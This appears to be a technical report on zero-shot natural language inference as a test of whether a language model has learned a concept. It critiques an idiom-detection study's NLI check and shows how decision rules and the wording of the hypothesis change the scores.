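# Testing whether a language model has learned a concept with zero-shot natural language inference

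## The test and the idiom study that used it

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one text, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise (entailment), contradicts it (contradiction), or does neither (neutral). Yin, Hay and Roth (2019), in *Benchmarking Zero-shot Text Classification*, proposed that a model trained for this task could also serve as a general text classifier. To identify sports news without first collecting labelled examples of it, a researcher gives the model a news item as the premise and "this text is about sports" as the hypothesis. If the model answers "entailment", the item counts as sports news.

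The same procedure can test whether a language model has learned an abstract concept. The reasoning is that if a model sorts sentences correctly by the concept without any labelled examples, it must have learned the concept from ordinary text. By the same reasoning, a model that does no better than chance has not learned it. Jakhotiya, Kumar and colleagues (2022) applied this reasoning to idioms in *JARVix at SemEval-2022 Task 2*. They concluded that the models they tested had not learned a concept of idiomaticity, the property of an expression whose meaning in context does not come from the meanings of its words.

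### From predicting text to answering NLI questions

The two models in that study, BART and RoBERTa, both started out as pretrained models, meaning language models trained only to predict text. Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019), in *RoBERTa*, used a fill-in-the-blank exercise. The training program picks 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in a passage, replaces most of them with a blank, and adjusts the model so that it predicts the originals better. Lewis, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *BART*, blanked out 30% of the tokens, often several in a row, shuffled the sentences, and trained the model to write out the original document. Neither exercise needs human labels, since the original text supplies the right answers. Both teams trained on about 160 gigabytes of English books, Wikipedia, news, stories and web pages.

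A pretrained model has no built-in way of choosing between entailment, neutral and contradiction. To add one, researchers put a small classifying layer on top and train the whole thing further on pairs that people have labelled. For BART and RoBERTa the pairs came from the Multi-Genre NLI dataset (MNLI), which Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, built from ten kinds of written and spoken American English. They showed paid workers a sentence and asked for three new ones: one definitely correct given the original, one that might be correct, and one definitely incorrect. The result was 433,000 pairs, of which these are three:

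| Premise | Hypothesis | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| At 8:34, the Boston Center controller received a third transmission from American 11 | The Boston Center controller got a third transmission from American 11. | entailment |
| I am a lacto-vegetarian. | I enjoy eating cheese too much to abstain from dairy. | neutral |
| Met my first girlfriend that way. | I didn't meet my first girlfriend until later. | contradiction |

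People sometimes disagree about how to label a pair. Four further workers judged the lacto-vegetarian pair, and one chose entailment. Across all the pairs that Williams and colleagues had people judge again, 88.7% of individual judgments matched the majority label.

In this report, an NLI model is a pretrained model with this further training. The two in question are BART-large-MNLI and RoBERTa-large-MNLI.

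Lewis and colleagues report that both models are about 90% accurate on MNLI pairs held back from training, so neither is bad at NLI as MNLI defines it, even if it fails on idioms.

### Two meanings of "zero-shot"

Yin and colleagues define zero-shot classification strictly, as classification by a model that never gets labelled data for the labels it is tested on. Training on MNLI is allowed, because nobody labelled its sentence pairs as "sports" or "anger". The Hugging Face page for the BART model *bart-large-mnli* has an example of this working well. Given the sentence "one day I will see the world" and the labels travel, cooking and dancing, the model gives travel a score of 99.4%.

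Some idiom research uses "zero-shot" in a different sense. *SemEval-2022 Task 2* (Tayyar Madabushi, Gow-Smith and colleagues, 2022) describes a public competition in detecting and representing idioms. In its "Zero Shot" track, the test sentences contain none of the expressions used in the training sentences. Competitors still get 4,491 training sentences covering 236 expressions, each sentence with a label for idiomatic or non-idiomatic use, so they can train their systems on idiomaticity before the test.

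Jakhotiya and colleagues acknowledge that this departs from the traditional definition. Their NLI check is zero-shot in the strict sense, since it uses no labelled examples of idiomaticity, but it confusingly appears under the heading "Zero-shot learning" alongside classifiers that had thousands. Below, "zero-shot" has the strict sense unless the text names the competition's track.

### One paragraph in a four-page paper

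Most of the paper describes the classifiers that the team, JARVix, trained for the competition's idiom-detection task. The abstract covers only those classifiers, not the NLI test. JARVix submitted after the official evaluation had closed, so the organisers list its scores without a rank.

Jakhotiya and colleagues describe the NLI check in three sentences of their methods section. They ran BART-large-MNLI and RoBERTa-large-MNLI "with the hypothesis as 'idiom'" and without training data. The macro-F1 scores, which average a measure of accuracy over the idiomatic and non-idiomatic classes, were 0.51 and 0.50, about what guessing would give. The team wrote that this "proves that there is no semantically learnt concept of 'idiomaticity' by the model".

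The paper gives too little detail to repeat the check. It does not state which sentences were used. Elsewhere, it uses the competition's development split as held-out data because the organisers had not released the test labels, so my best guess is that the scores come from the 739 sentences in that split.

 

They also don't say which languages the check covered. Of those 739 sentences, 273 are in Portuguese, and both NLI models are English. According to Microsoft's *roberta-large-mnli* page, the model was pretrained on English text and then trained on MNLI, which is also in English. Jakhotiya and colleagues chose multilingual models for their trained classifiers because the data is in two languages. If they ran the NLI check on both languages, more than a third of the sentences were in a language neither model was built for, which would make the low scores much less surprising.

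The wording of the hypothesis is also uncertain. It may have been the bare word "idiom", or the software may have inserted the word into a hypothesis template, a sentence with a slot for it. The sample code from Hugging Face uses the template "This example is ...", which would have produced the ungrammatical "This example is idiom." The authors don't report the decision threshold, the entailment probability above which a sentence counted as containing an idiom. They also give no confusion matrix, the table of how many idiomatic and non-idiomatic sentences got each answer, so readers cannot work out how often either model answered yes or how its mistakes were split between the two classes.

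Omissions like these are ordinary for a side remark in a short competition paper. They matter here because of the word "proves".

### The sentences and their labels

The data is much better documented than the check. In *AStitchInLanguageModels*, Tayyar Madabushi, Gow-Smith and colleagues (2021) had 12 judges search the web for natural sentences containing a target noun compound, such as "gold mine" or "night owl". The judges looked for seven to ten examples of each meaning of each compound, and kept the sentences before and after as context. The full collection has 4,558 English examples and 1,872 Portuguese ones.

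The dataset's main advance is that it includes the same expression in different uses. In earlier datasets that included context, each expression was always idiomatic or always literal, so a system could do well by memorising which was which. Here "gold mine" is idiomatic in a sentence that describes search data as a gold mine for marketing, literal in a news report about an accident at the Qixia gold mine, and a proper noun in a review of a restaurant named the Gold Mine.

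The competition needs a yes or no, so the dataset's authors sorted the awkward cases by rule. Proper nouns count as non-idiomatic. "Meta usage", where an expression keeps its literal meaning inside a larger metaphor, counts as idiomatic; their example is "Let the Word of God be our life vest to keep us afloat". The appendix to the dataset paper gives the resulting balance for the development split:

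| Language | Expressions | Idiomatic | of which meta usage | Non-idiomatic | of which proper nouns | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 30 | 182 | 11 | 284 | 110 | 466 |
| Portuguese | 20 | 154 | 1 | 119 | 23 | 273 |
| Both | 50 | 336 | 12 | 403 | 133 | 739 |

Idiomatic uses make up 39% of the English sentences and 56% of the Portuguese ones. The judges were instructed to find examples of every meaning, so these shares don't measure how often people use the expressions idiomatically. In a third of the non-idiomatic sentences, the expression is a proper noun. Labeling these sentences non-idiomatic is a convention that no one could guess from the word "idiom" alone.

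People who know the conventions apply them consistently. Two judges labelled each example, and their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.887 for English and 0.807 for Portuguese, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. Many of the disagreements concerned proper nouns, meta usage, or whether an example was good enough to keep. Agreement this high makes noisy labels a poor explanation for scores near chance.

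A mismatch between label and hypothesis is a better candidate. Each label describes the target expression, but the hypothesis "idiom" does not mention that expression. If a sentence about a real gold mine contained some other idiom, an NLI model that answered entailment would be correct, but its answer would be scored as an error. The dataset supplies the target expression with every sentence, but Jakhotiya and colleagues do not mention passing it to the NLI models.

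### Three different claims

The three sentences of the NLI check run together three claims that need different evidence:

- **Pretraining text:** idioms were absent from it, or at least not "used explicitly" in it.
- **Concept:** the model has not learned what idiomaticity is.
- **Word:** the NLI model cannot apply the word "idiom" correctly to these sentences.

The idiom study used NLI to check whether its test idioms were close to absent from the model's pretraining text. This was a sensible concern, because idioms the model has already met are not really unseen. But an NLI score can't settle the question, since a model can read a great many idioms without learning to classify them. Settling it requires searching the text, and what is known about the text makes near-absence very unlikely. Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues searched over half a terabyte of news pages from the first half of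 2020 and found about 220,000 English sentences containing their expressions. Liu and colleagues had pretrained RoBERTa on 76 gigabytes of English news from the same web archive, covering September 2016 to February 2019. At the same density, that news would contain some 30,000 such sentences. The estimate is crude, but it would have to be too high by a factor of thousands for the expressions to be close to absent.

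"Explicitly" may have meant text that labels an expression as an idiom, as a dictionary does. An NLI score could not settle that narrower claim either.

The authors say they have proved that the model has no concept of idiomaticity, but it is not clear which model this claim covers. They tested BART and RoBERTa after training on MNLI, not the pretrained models themselves or the models from which they built their classifiers, which include multilingual BERT and XLM-RoBERTa. Even for the two NLI models, the result does not establish the claim. A model without the concept should score near chance, but so might a model that has the concept and is tested with a one-word hypothesis, a badly placed threshold or sentences in Portuguese.

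The scores bear directly only on the claim about the word. Unless the unreported details undermine it, that claim is well supported: neither model could distinguish the idiomatic uses from the rest with this hypothesis, decision rule and set of sentences.

### The steps of the test

Testing whether a pretrained model has learned a concept takes eight steps. Choices made in steps 3 to 6 can change the score even when the model stays the same.

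1. A laboratory pretrains a language model on unlabelled text.
2. The laboratory, or someone else, trains it further on labelled NLI pairs, usually MNLI.
3. The researcher picks sentences that people have labelled for the concept, and keeps the labels away from the model.
4. The researcher writes the concept as a hypothesis, either as a bare word or inside a template.
5. The NLI model takes each sentence as the premise, together with the hypothesis, and returns probabilities for entailment, neutral and contradiction.
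6. A decision rule turns the probabilities into a yes or no. Yin and colleagues merge neutral into "non-entailment", while the sample code from Hugging Face discards neutral and compares entailment with contradiction alone.
7. The researcher compares the answers with the labels and computes a score, here macro-F1.
8. From the score, the researcher infers whether the model has the concept.

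## How an NLI model turns a concept into a yes or no

Step 5 of the test scores a sentence, and step 6 turns the scores into a yes or no. Scoring works in much the same way for all the common models, but decision rules differ and can give opposite answers from the same scores.

### From two texts to three probabilities

The software joins the premise and the hypothesis into a single sequence, with markers between them. If the sequence is too long, Hugging Face's sample code for BART-large-MNLI shortens only the premise. The model processes both texts together, so the words in one can affect how it represents the words in the other. This helps with pairs like the one Laurer's *DeBERTa-v3-base-mnli* gives as an example for another NLI model. The premise describes someone who at first liked a movie and then found it disappointing, and the hypothesis is "The movie was good." A program that only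 looked for related words would find "liked" and "good" and might well answer yes.

The classifying layer on top of the model produces three raw scores, one each for entailment, neutral and contradiction. Call them $s_E$, $s_N$ and $s_C$. They can be any positive or negative numbers. The softmax function converts them into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$P(\text{entailment}) = \frac{e^{s_E}}{e^{s_E} + e^{s_N} + e^{s_C}}$$

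The formulas for neutral and contradiction have the same denominator, with $e^{s_N}$ or $e^{s_C}$ on top. The probabilities depend only on the differences between the scores, so adding 5 to all three scores would leave every probability unchanged. A positive entailment score therefore doesn't mean yes by itself.

Often the model assigns nearly all the probability to one label. SHAP's *Multi-Input Text Explanation*, a tutorial for a software package that explains model outputs, runs BART on the premise "A boy is jumping on skateboard in the middle of a red bridge" and the hypothesis "The boy skates down the sidewalk." The model assigns 99.95% to contradiction, 0.03% to neutral and 0.02% to entailment. Any sensible decision rule would turn that into a no.

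NLI models output their three scores in different orders. BART-large-MNLI puts contradiction first and entailment last, while Laurer's model does the reverse. The sample code for BART selects scores by position, so anyone who reused it unchanged on Laurer's model would read the probability of contradiction as the probability that the concept is present. If the model's answers were already near chance, they would stay near chance after this mistake, so it would probably go unnoticed.

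### Four decision rules

Suppose the premise is "My sister is a night owl", the hypothesis is "This text contains an idiom", and the model's raw scores (invented for this example) are 0.2 for entailment, 2.0 for neutral and -1.0 for contradiction. The exponentials of these scores are 1.22, 7.39 and 0.37, which add up to 8.98. Dividing each exponential by the total gives probabilities of 0.14 for entailment, 0.82 for neutral and 0.04 for contradiction.

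| Decision rule | Condition for a yes | Answer in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Highest of three | Entailment is more probable than neutral and more probable than contradiction | No (0.14 against 0.82 for neutral) |
| Neutral merged with contradiction | Entailment is more probable than the other two combined | No (0.14 against 0.86) |
| Neutral dropped | Entailment is more probable than contradiction | Yes (0.77 against 0.23) |
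| Competing labels | Entailment scores higher for this hypothesis than for any rival hypothesis | Depends on the rivals |

The 0.77 comes from leaving neutral out of the softmax:

$$\frac{e^{s_E}}{e^{s_E} + e^{s_C}} = \frac{1.22}{1.22 + 0.37} = 0.77$$

So under two of the rules, this output means that the sentence contains no idiom, but dropping neutral changes the answer to yes for the same output.

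All four rules are used in practice. The sample code on Hugging Face's *nli-deberta-v3-large* page takes the highest of the three answers. Yin and colleagues merged neutral with contradiction before training, so their model had only two possible answers. With a three-answer model, a researcher can get a similar effect by adding the neutral and contradiction probabilities. Hugging Face's code for BART drops neutral.

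With the usual cut-off of 0.5, merging neutral with contradiction is the strictest rule and dropping neutral is the most lenient. Probabilities of 0.40 for entailment, 0.35 for neutral and 0.25 for contradiction give a yes under "highest of three" but a no under merging. Dropping neutral can give a yes even when the model assigns a very high probability to neutral, meaning that the sentence leaves the matter open. If entailment has a probability of 0.02, neutral 0.97 and contradiction 0.01, dropping neutral raises entailment to 0.67, which is a yes.

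Dropping neutral is still reasonable. In MNLI, a neutral hypothesis is one that might be true. People rarely write sentences that state whether they contain an idiom, so "neutral" is arguably the right answer for almost every sentence in an idiom dataset, and a rule that counted neutral as no could answer no nearly every time. Comparing entailment with contradiction at least uses any remaining difference between their scores, but it doesn't show whether that difference reflects idiomaticity or a quirk of the wording.

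When there are several candidate labels, the researcher writes one hypothesis per label and runs the model once for each. *A weakly supervised textual entailment approach to zero-shot text classification* (Pàmies, Llop and colleagues, 2023) describes the two usual ways to choose labels from the resulting scores. If each text has exactly one correct label, the researcher picks the label with the highest entailment score. If a text can have several, the researcher accepts every label that scores above a threshold.

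For idioms, a natural competing hypothesis would be one such as "This text is literal". Suppose it gets an entailment score of -0.5 for the night owl sentence. A softmax over the two entailment scores then gives the idiom hypothesis 0.67, and the answer is yes. If the competing hypothesis scored 1.0 instead, the idiom hypothesis would get 0.31 and the answer would be no, even though its own entailment score had not changed. This method also selects one of the hypotheses even when the model gives both very low entailment scores.

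### What the Hugging Face pipeline does with one label

Many researchers never write a decision rule, because they use the zero-shot classification pipeline in Hugging Face's Transformers library. When Pàmies and colleagues wrote, the pipeline's default model was BART-large-MNLI, which had more than a million downloads a month.

Like the sample code, the pipeline uses the template "This example is ..." unless the user supplies another one. According to the documentation, this default works well in many cases, but other templates may be worth trying. If there are several labels, their scores sum to 1 by default. In one of the documentation's examples, a customer has an urgent problem with an iPhone, and the labels are "urgent", "not urgent", "phone", "tablet" and "computer". BART-large-MNLI gives "urgent" 0.504 and "phone" 0.479. Both labels are correct, but "phone" scores below one half because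 it shares the total with "urgent".

Users can turn off the competition between labels with the `multi_label` setting. The pipeline then scores each label separately by dropping the neutral score and comparing entailment with contradiction. In this mode, the earlier example "one day I will see the world" gets 0.995 for travel and 0.938 for an added label, exploration.

If "idiom" were the only label, the competing-labels rule would give every sentence a score of 1, because a softmax over one number is always 1. The pipeline's code therefore uses the neutral-dropped calculation whenever there is only one label, regardless of the user's setting.

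The model returns a number between 0 and 1, and the user has to choose the threshold that counts as a yes. That choice can change the final score considerably. The output also includes a ranked list of labels, but when there is only one label, it always ranks first, even if its score is 0.01.

If Jakhotiya and colleagues ran the pipeline with "idiom" as the only label, they compared entailment with contradiction and ignored neutral. They might equally have written their own code and taken the highest-scoring of the three answers, which is enough to change the result from yes to no in the invented example above.

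### The argument behind the method

In 2019, Yin and colleagues began their case for the method with how people classify things. Someone sorting news can recognise a sports story without having seen thousands of labelled examples. They understand the question (what is this text about?) and the label (sports), combine them into a statement, and judge whether it is true of the text. People can do this with a label they have never used before.

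An ordinary trained classifier can't use the meaning of its labels, because its training data replaces names like "sports" and "politics" with index numbers. The classifier learns which texts go with which number. An NLI model receives the label as words, so it can, at least in principle, use their meaning. It also has no fixed list of labels, since any statement can serve as a hypothesis.

The method is a valid test for a concept only if the model needs the concept to get the answers right. The model might instead rely on words in the text that often occur near the label, as "goal" and "match" do with "sports".

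### Results with no labelled data

Yin and colleagues tried the method on three tasks, chosen so that the labels would describe different aspects of a text:

- **Topic:** questions and answers from Yahoo, in ten categories such as health and sports. The hypothesis was "this text is about ...".
- **Emotion:** tweets, fairy tales, descriptions of events and artificial sentences, with nine emotions plus "none". The hypothesis was "this text expresses ...".
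- **Situation:** texts about emergencies, with eleven types of need or problem plus "none". The hypothesis was "The people there need ...", and a text could have several labels.

The NLI models were versions of BERT, an older pretrained model than BART and RoBERTa. The team trained one version on MNLI, one on FEVER (a dataset for checking claims against evidence) and one on RTE (another entailment dataset). For each label, they tested the label's name and its dictionary definition, and accepted the label if the model predicted entailment for either.

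The zero-shot results are below. Topic scores are accuracy in percent, and the other two are F1 scores averaged over labels, with common labels weighted more heavily.

| Method | Topic | Emotion | Situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always choose the most common label | 10.0 | 5.9 | 11.0 |
| Compare word vectors (Word2Vec) | 35.7 | 6.9 | 15.6 |
| Compare words through Wikipedia articles (ESA) | 28.6 | 8.0 | 26.0 |
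| BERT trained to match Wikipedia articles with their categories | 52.1 | 21.2 | 27.7 |
| BERT trained on MNLI | 37.9 | 22.3 | 15.4 |
| BERT trained on FEVER | 40.1 | 24.7 | 21.0 |
| BERT trained on RTE | 43.8 | 12.6 | 37.2 |
| The three NLI models combined | 45.7 | 25.2 | 38.0 |

The MNLI model beat the majority baseline on all three tasks, although it had never done any of them before. On topics, however, it was only about two points ahead of Word2Vec, which adds up a vector for each word in the text and checks how close the total is to the label. On situations, it was level with Word2Vec and well behind ESA. Its scores on these two tasks give little reason to think that it was doing more than matching related words.

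The emotion results are better evidence. The word-matching methods barely beat the majority baseline, while the MNLI model scored 22.3. Yin and colleagues suggest that recognizing emotions takes more inference. In their example, a text describes a brother who was very late getting home from work, and the correct label is fear, but no word in the text is close to "fear". But the BERT model trained on Wikipedia categories scored 21.2 without any NLI data, so the advantage over word matching may come largely from BERT rather than from entailment.

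The choice of NLI dataset also made a large difference. The RTE model scored more than twice as high as the MNLI model on situations, but the MNLI model scored higher on emotions. A researcher who tested only situations with the MNLI model would have concluded that BERT had barely any grasp of the labels, even though the RTE model would have given a fairly impressive result.

Yin and colleagues found that the combined model did well on the situation labels "water", "shelter" and "food", and worst on "regime change", "evacuation" and "infrastructure". They attributed the worst results to the labels' "over-abstract meaning". They thought the model did well on the other three partly because the labels are common words that a system can easily match to the text, and partly because those situations are more frequent in the data.

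If abstractness causes the lower scores, a test of idiomaticity may also score poorly, since idiomaticity is more abstract than any of these labels. But the evidence that abstractness is the cause is weak. Only 51 test texts had the label "regime change", against 472 for "food", and a rare label tends to get a lower F1 even when the model is equally good at recognising it, because a larger share of the model's yes answers are false alarms. Frequency can't fully explain the differences in score either, since "infrastructure" and "water" had similar numbers of texts (271 and 289). The template may also contribute. "The people there need water" describes a water shortage well, but "The people there need regime change" is a political opinion, and a text can report a change of regime without supporting it.

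The explanation for the successes applies more directly to idioms. A text about a water shortage usually mentions water, but a sentence that uses "night owl" idiomatically is unlikely to contain the word "idiom" or anything related to it, so a model that relies on matching the label to the text would have nothing to match.

### NLI classifiers and prompted models in 2026

In 2023, entailment was still the most popular approach to zero-shot classification, according to Pàmies and colleagues. They acknowledged that it was unstable and relied too much on superficial word patterns, but saw no better alternative in the literature. Better alternatives now exist, at least for labelling text.

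Aarab (2026), in *BTZSC*, compared the zero-shot performance of 38 models on 22 English datasets covering topics, sentiment, intentions and emotions. The highest-scoring label won. These are the average macro-F1 scores for BART-large-MNLI and for the best model of each main type:

| Model | Type | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| BART-large-MNLI | NLI classifier | 0.51 |
| DeBERTa-v3-large, trained on five NLI datasets | NLI classifier | 0.60 |
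| GTE-large-en-v1.5 | Embedding model (represents text and label separately, then compares them) | 0.62 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct (12 billion parameters) | Prompted language model | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-Reranker-8B | Reranker (built to sort search results by relevance) | 0.72 |

BART's 0.51 is the same number as in the idiom study, but it means something different here because several of these datasets have dozens of labels, one of them 77, and guessing on them would score far below 0.5. BART's results also varied a lot by task, from 0.84 on sentiment to 0.37 on topics.

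Aarab also compared NLI models trained on three answers with models trained with neutral and contradiction merged, and found little difference overall. That may not hold for a test with a single hypothesis, because the benchmark picks the label with the highest entailment score and doesn't use the neutral score.

Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, tested 19 prompted models from families such as Claude, Gemini and GPT, along with several smaller systems, including the NLI classifier ModernBERT-large-zeroshot-v2.0. One task was to sort texts into four kinds of figurative language, including idiom. The best prompted model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, had a macro-F1 of 0.925. The NLI classifier had a macro-F1 of 0.115 and an accuracy of 0.250.

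Judging by those two numbers, the NLI classifier was probably choosing one label for nearly every text. With four classes of equal size, a classifier that always gave the same answer would have an accuracy of 0.25 and a macro-F1 of 0.10. This can happen because the model hasn't learned the four categories, or because one hypothesis gets a higher entailment score than the others whatever the text is. Under the competing-labels rule, such a bias would hide any real differences between the texts.

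The NLI classifier did much better on emotions, where its accuracy of 0.657 beat the best prompted model's 0.618. This may not be a fair zero-shot result, because the classifier may have been trained on the same task. Its developer, Moritz Laurer, had helped compile a pool of datasets for training models across tasks, and Aarab later took the BTZSC datasets from that pool. They include social media posts labelled with six emotions, apparently the same collection that Ibrahim and Zaki used.

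A researcher who only needs labels will now usually get more accurate ones from a prompted model, though an NLI classifier is small enough to run cheaply on local hardware. The high scores of newer models show that the task is feasible, but they don't show whether BART has learned idiomaticity. Wording also still matters with prompting. *Navigating the Prompt Space* (2026) tested common prompting choices on two social science tasks, found that results varied with the prompt, the task and the model, and recommended a separate validation for each use.

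## How the wording of the hypothesis changes the result

An NLI model receives only the words a researcher chose to represent a concept, so the score depends on both the wording and the model. Jakhotiya and colleagues report only one wording, "Idiom", which has three problems. It isn't a statement, it doesn't mention the expression being labelled, and it concerns the language of the sentence, whereas NLI training is mostly about the content of sentences.

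### "Idiom" is not a statement

Entailment is a relation between claims. Gubelmann, Kalouli and colleagues (2023), in *When Truth Matters*, point out that one text can follow from another only if it is clear what would make each of them true. At a minimum, each text has to refer to something and state something about it. The single word "idiom" doesn't do that, so strictly speaking no sentence entails or contradicts it.

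MNLI contains many premises that make no claim. Its creators took the premises from ordinary writing and speech with little filtering, so some are questions, commands or fragments. One worker had to contradict the premise "The kids" and wrote "The adults." In a random sample of 1,000 premises, Gubelmann and colleagues found 153 that made no claim. They also put together 1,218 pairs with such premises, where neutral is the only logically correct answer, and tested three models trained on MNLI, including RoBERTa-large. On average, the models chose neutral 32% of the time, about as often as random guessing would.

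When given a fragment, an MNLI model often predicts entailment or contradiction rather than neutral, presumably because of how the words relate to each other, as "kids" relates to "adults". The fragments in this experiment were all premises, but there is little reason to expect more neutral predictions when the hypothesis is a fragment.

A single word such as "idiom" is not a claim, so a text cannot entail it. This is the easiest of the problems to fix, because the word can be put into a sentence such as "This text contains an idiom." The problem may not have arisen in the idiom study, if the software put the word into a sentence template.

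### The label concerns one expression

Jakhotiya and colleagues' abstract describes the task as determining "if a given sentence contains an idiom or not", but the competition's labels concern only the target expression. A model can therefore lose marks for recognising a different idiom. In the invented sentence "They called it a day and threw the big fish back", the target "big fish" is literal, so a model that answers yes because of "called it a day" gets it wrong.

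A rough calculation shows how much this mismatch could matter. Suppose the test used the 739 development sentences, of which 336 are idiomatic and 403 are not, and a perfect model detected every idiom. If a fifth of the 403 non-idiomatic sentences contained some other idiom, the model would wrongly label 81 sentences as idiomatic. Its F1 would be 0.892 on the idiomatic class and 0.888 on the other, for a macro-F1 of 0.89. If half of them contained another idiom, the macro-F1 would be 0.72. For it to fall to 0.51, about four in five would have to contain one, which is implausible. The mismatch can lower a good model's score, but it can't by itself explain a score at chance.

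A researcher can avoid the mismatch by naming the expression in the hypothesis, as in "In this text, 'big fish' is an idiom." According to *HiJoNLP at SemEval-2022 Task 2* (2022), the competition's organisers did something similar in their one-shot baseline, which received the expression as a second input alongside the sentence.

### Statements about language and statements about the world

For each premise in MNLI, the instructions told workers to write an entailed sentence that was "definitely correct about the situation or event in the line". Given "My sister is a night owl", a worker might have written "My sister stays up late". Hardly anyone would have written "This sentence contains an idiom", because that isn't about the sister.

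One could argue that the correct NLI answer to such a hypothesis is entailment, since the workers were allowed to use what they knew about the world, which includes English idioms, or that it is neutral, since the situation in the premise leaves open how anyone words it. Both answers are reasonable, so a model that has fully learned "night owl" could answer neutral every time. How much this harms the test depends on the decision rule.

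Hypotheses about the text sometimes work. Yin and colleagues got useful results with "This text is about sports", which a model can judge from the events in the text, such as somebody scoring a goal. But the events in the night owl sentence don't help a model judge whether it contains an idiom.

The alternative is a hypothesis about content, which replaces the expression with a paraphrase. Here are both kinds for the sentence "Search data is a gold mine for marketers", along with a third hypothesis that takes the expression literally:

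| Kind of hypothesis | Hypothesis | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| About language | In this text, "gold mine" is an idiom. | Entailment, or arguably neutral |
| About content, idiomatic meaning | Search data is a source of fortune for marketers. | Entailment |
| About content, literal meaning | Search data is a place where marketers dig for gold. | Contradiction |

The literal version is a useful control for word overlap. The sentence and the "source of fortune" hypothesis share most of their words, and a model might predict entailment for that reason alone. If it predicts entailment for the idiomatic paraphrase but not for the literal one, word overlap is a less likely explanation.

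*Investigating Idiomaticity in Word Representations* (2024) describes a dataset that could supply many such pairs, covering 280 English and 180 Portuguese noun compounds. In some pairs, a synonym replaces the whole compound, and in others, synonyms replace its individual words, so "panda car" becomes "bear automobile".

Literal uses need more care. *HIT at SemEval-2022 Task 2* (2022) gives an example from the competition about "removing a big fish from a net". Replacing "big fish" with "important person" produces a hypothesis that clearly doesn't follow from the sentence. "Gold mine" is harder because a real gold mine may also be a source of fortune, so a literal sentence could entail the idiomatic paraphrase. Somebody would have to check the paraphrases against the sentences, but that isn't much work with 50 expressions in the development split.

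Hypotheses about content, however, test whether the model knows what "gold mine" means in this sentence, which isn't quite the same as having the concept of an idiom. A child can understand the expression without having that concept, and a linguist who has it may not know a particular idiom. If a model passed with hypotheses about content but failed with hypotheses about language, that would probably mean it understands idioms but can't classify them, at least when the question takes this form. If it failed with both, it might not understand the expressions.

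An NLI model may fail on the content itself. *IEKG* (2023), which presents a knowledge graph for idioms, cites work by Stowe and colleagues showing that NLI models do worse when idioms are present. Stowe and colleagues built the IMPLI dataset to test this, using entailment pairs that contain idioms and metaphors.

### Names against definitions

If a model knows what a label means, a good definition should work about as well as the label's name. Yin and colleagues also scored names and definitions separately. The definitions came from the dictionary WordNet, which defines sports as "an active diversion requiring physical exertion and competition". The table shows accuracy in percent for topics and weighted F1 for the other two tasks.

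| NLI training data | Topic: name | Topic: definition | Emotion: name | Emotion: definition | Situation: name | Situation: definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 43.4 | 17.2 | 21.2 | 16.8 | 14.7 | 11.8 |
| FEVER | 42.0 | 25.3 | 26.7 | 18.7 | 24.5 | 19.2 |
| RTE | 44.9 | 14.5 | 12.4 | 3.4 | 37.7 | 14.1 |

The definition did worse in all nine comparisons. On topics, the MNLI model's score on the same Yahoo questions and answers dropped from 43.4 to 17.2, when always choosing the same topic would score 10. The model looks fairly competent or close to useless depending on the wording.

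This also changes the comparison with word matching. The MNLI model led Word2Vec by about two points on topics with names and definitions together. With the name alone, it would have led by nearly eight points.

The low scores for definitions could mean that the models were matching the word "sports" to related words in the text, without having learned much about what sports are. But the definitions were also bad hypotheses. The one for anger has two noun phrases separated by a semicolon, and the one for shelter produces "The people there need a structure that provides privacy and protection from danger." Yin and colleagues suggested that people could write more natural statements, such as "the people there are starving" for food, but left that for later work.

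More recent evidence suggests that definitions from sources other than WordNet also cause trouble. In *EpiLens*, Perri, Cattuto and Paolotti (2026) classified 214 epidemiology papers in several ways, including by region and type of data. One of their baselines was a DeBERTa NLI model that took the title and abstract as the premise and "This paper is about [label name]" as the hypothesis. Replacing the label names with one-sentence definitions from their coding rules lowered the scores on most tasks.

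Their result for types of data is even closer to the idiom case. The most common label was "Traditional", meaning standard sources such as hospital admissions and case counts. The NLI model almost never chose it, and scored 0.018 on types of data, compared with 0.709 on regions. A score of 1 means that the predicted labels match the correct ones exactly. Perri and colleagues attribute the failure on "Traditional" to the label itself. Papers usually name the other kinds of data, such as mobility or economic data, but rarely describe their data as "traditional". A more specific template, "This paper uses ... data", didn't fix the problem. The titles and abstracts contained enough information to do much better, since a prompted language model given the same text scored 0.741 on types of data.

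"Idiom" is the same kind of label, because people who use an idiom seldom say that they are using one. The label's name can cause a very low score even when the text contains enough information, and changing the template may not be enough to raise it.

### One verb in the template

Ghilene, Niaouri and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of Socially Unacceptable Discourse with Zero-shot Learning*, changed a single word of the template. They wanted to detect hateful, offensive and similar speech in 12 datasets, and tried 19 verbs in the frame "this text ... hate speech", with other labels taking the place of "hate" in competing hypotheses. Their four models included both of the NLI models from the idiom study. These are the average F1 scores for six of the verbs:

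| Verb | RoBERTa-large-MNLI | BART-large-MNLI | mDeBERTa | XLM-RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| contains | 0.457 | 0.276 | 0.305 | 0.409 |
| has | 0.411 | 0.325 | 0.129 | 0.393 |
| expresses | 0.445 | 0.357 | 0.373 | 0.329 |
| discusses | 0.348 | 0.379 | 0.389 | 0.345 |
| questions | 0.326 | 0.420 | 0.164 | 0.286 |
| supports | 0.226 | 0.444 | 0.303 | 0.319 |

Of the 19 verbs, "contains" gave RoBERTa its best score and BART its worst, while "supports" did the reverse. A researcher who used only "contains" would conclude that RoBERTa is much better than BART at recognising this kind of speech, and one who used only "supports" would conclude the opposite. The difference in score between the best and worst verbs was 0.23 for RoBERTa, 0.17 for BART and 0.26 for mDeBERTa.

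The meaning of the verb doesn't explain the pattern. "Contains" and "has" are nearly synonymous here, but mDeBERTa scored more than twice as high with "contains". "Questions" was among BART's five best verbs, even though a hateful post doesn't usually question hate speech. This may be partly because the labels compete with each other. All the hypotheses for a post have the same verb, so an odd verb does no harm as long as it affects every label's score about equally. With a single hypothesis, as in the idiom study, there are no other labels to cancel out the effect.

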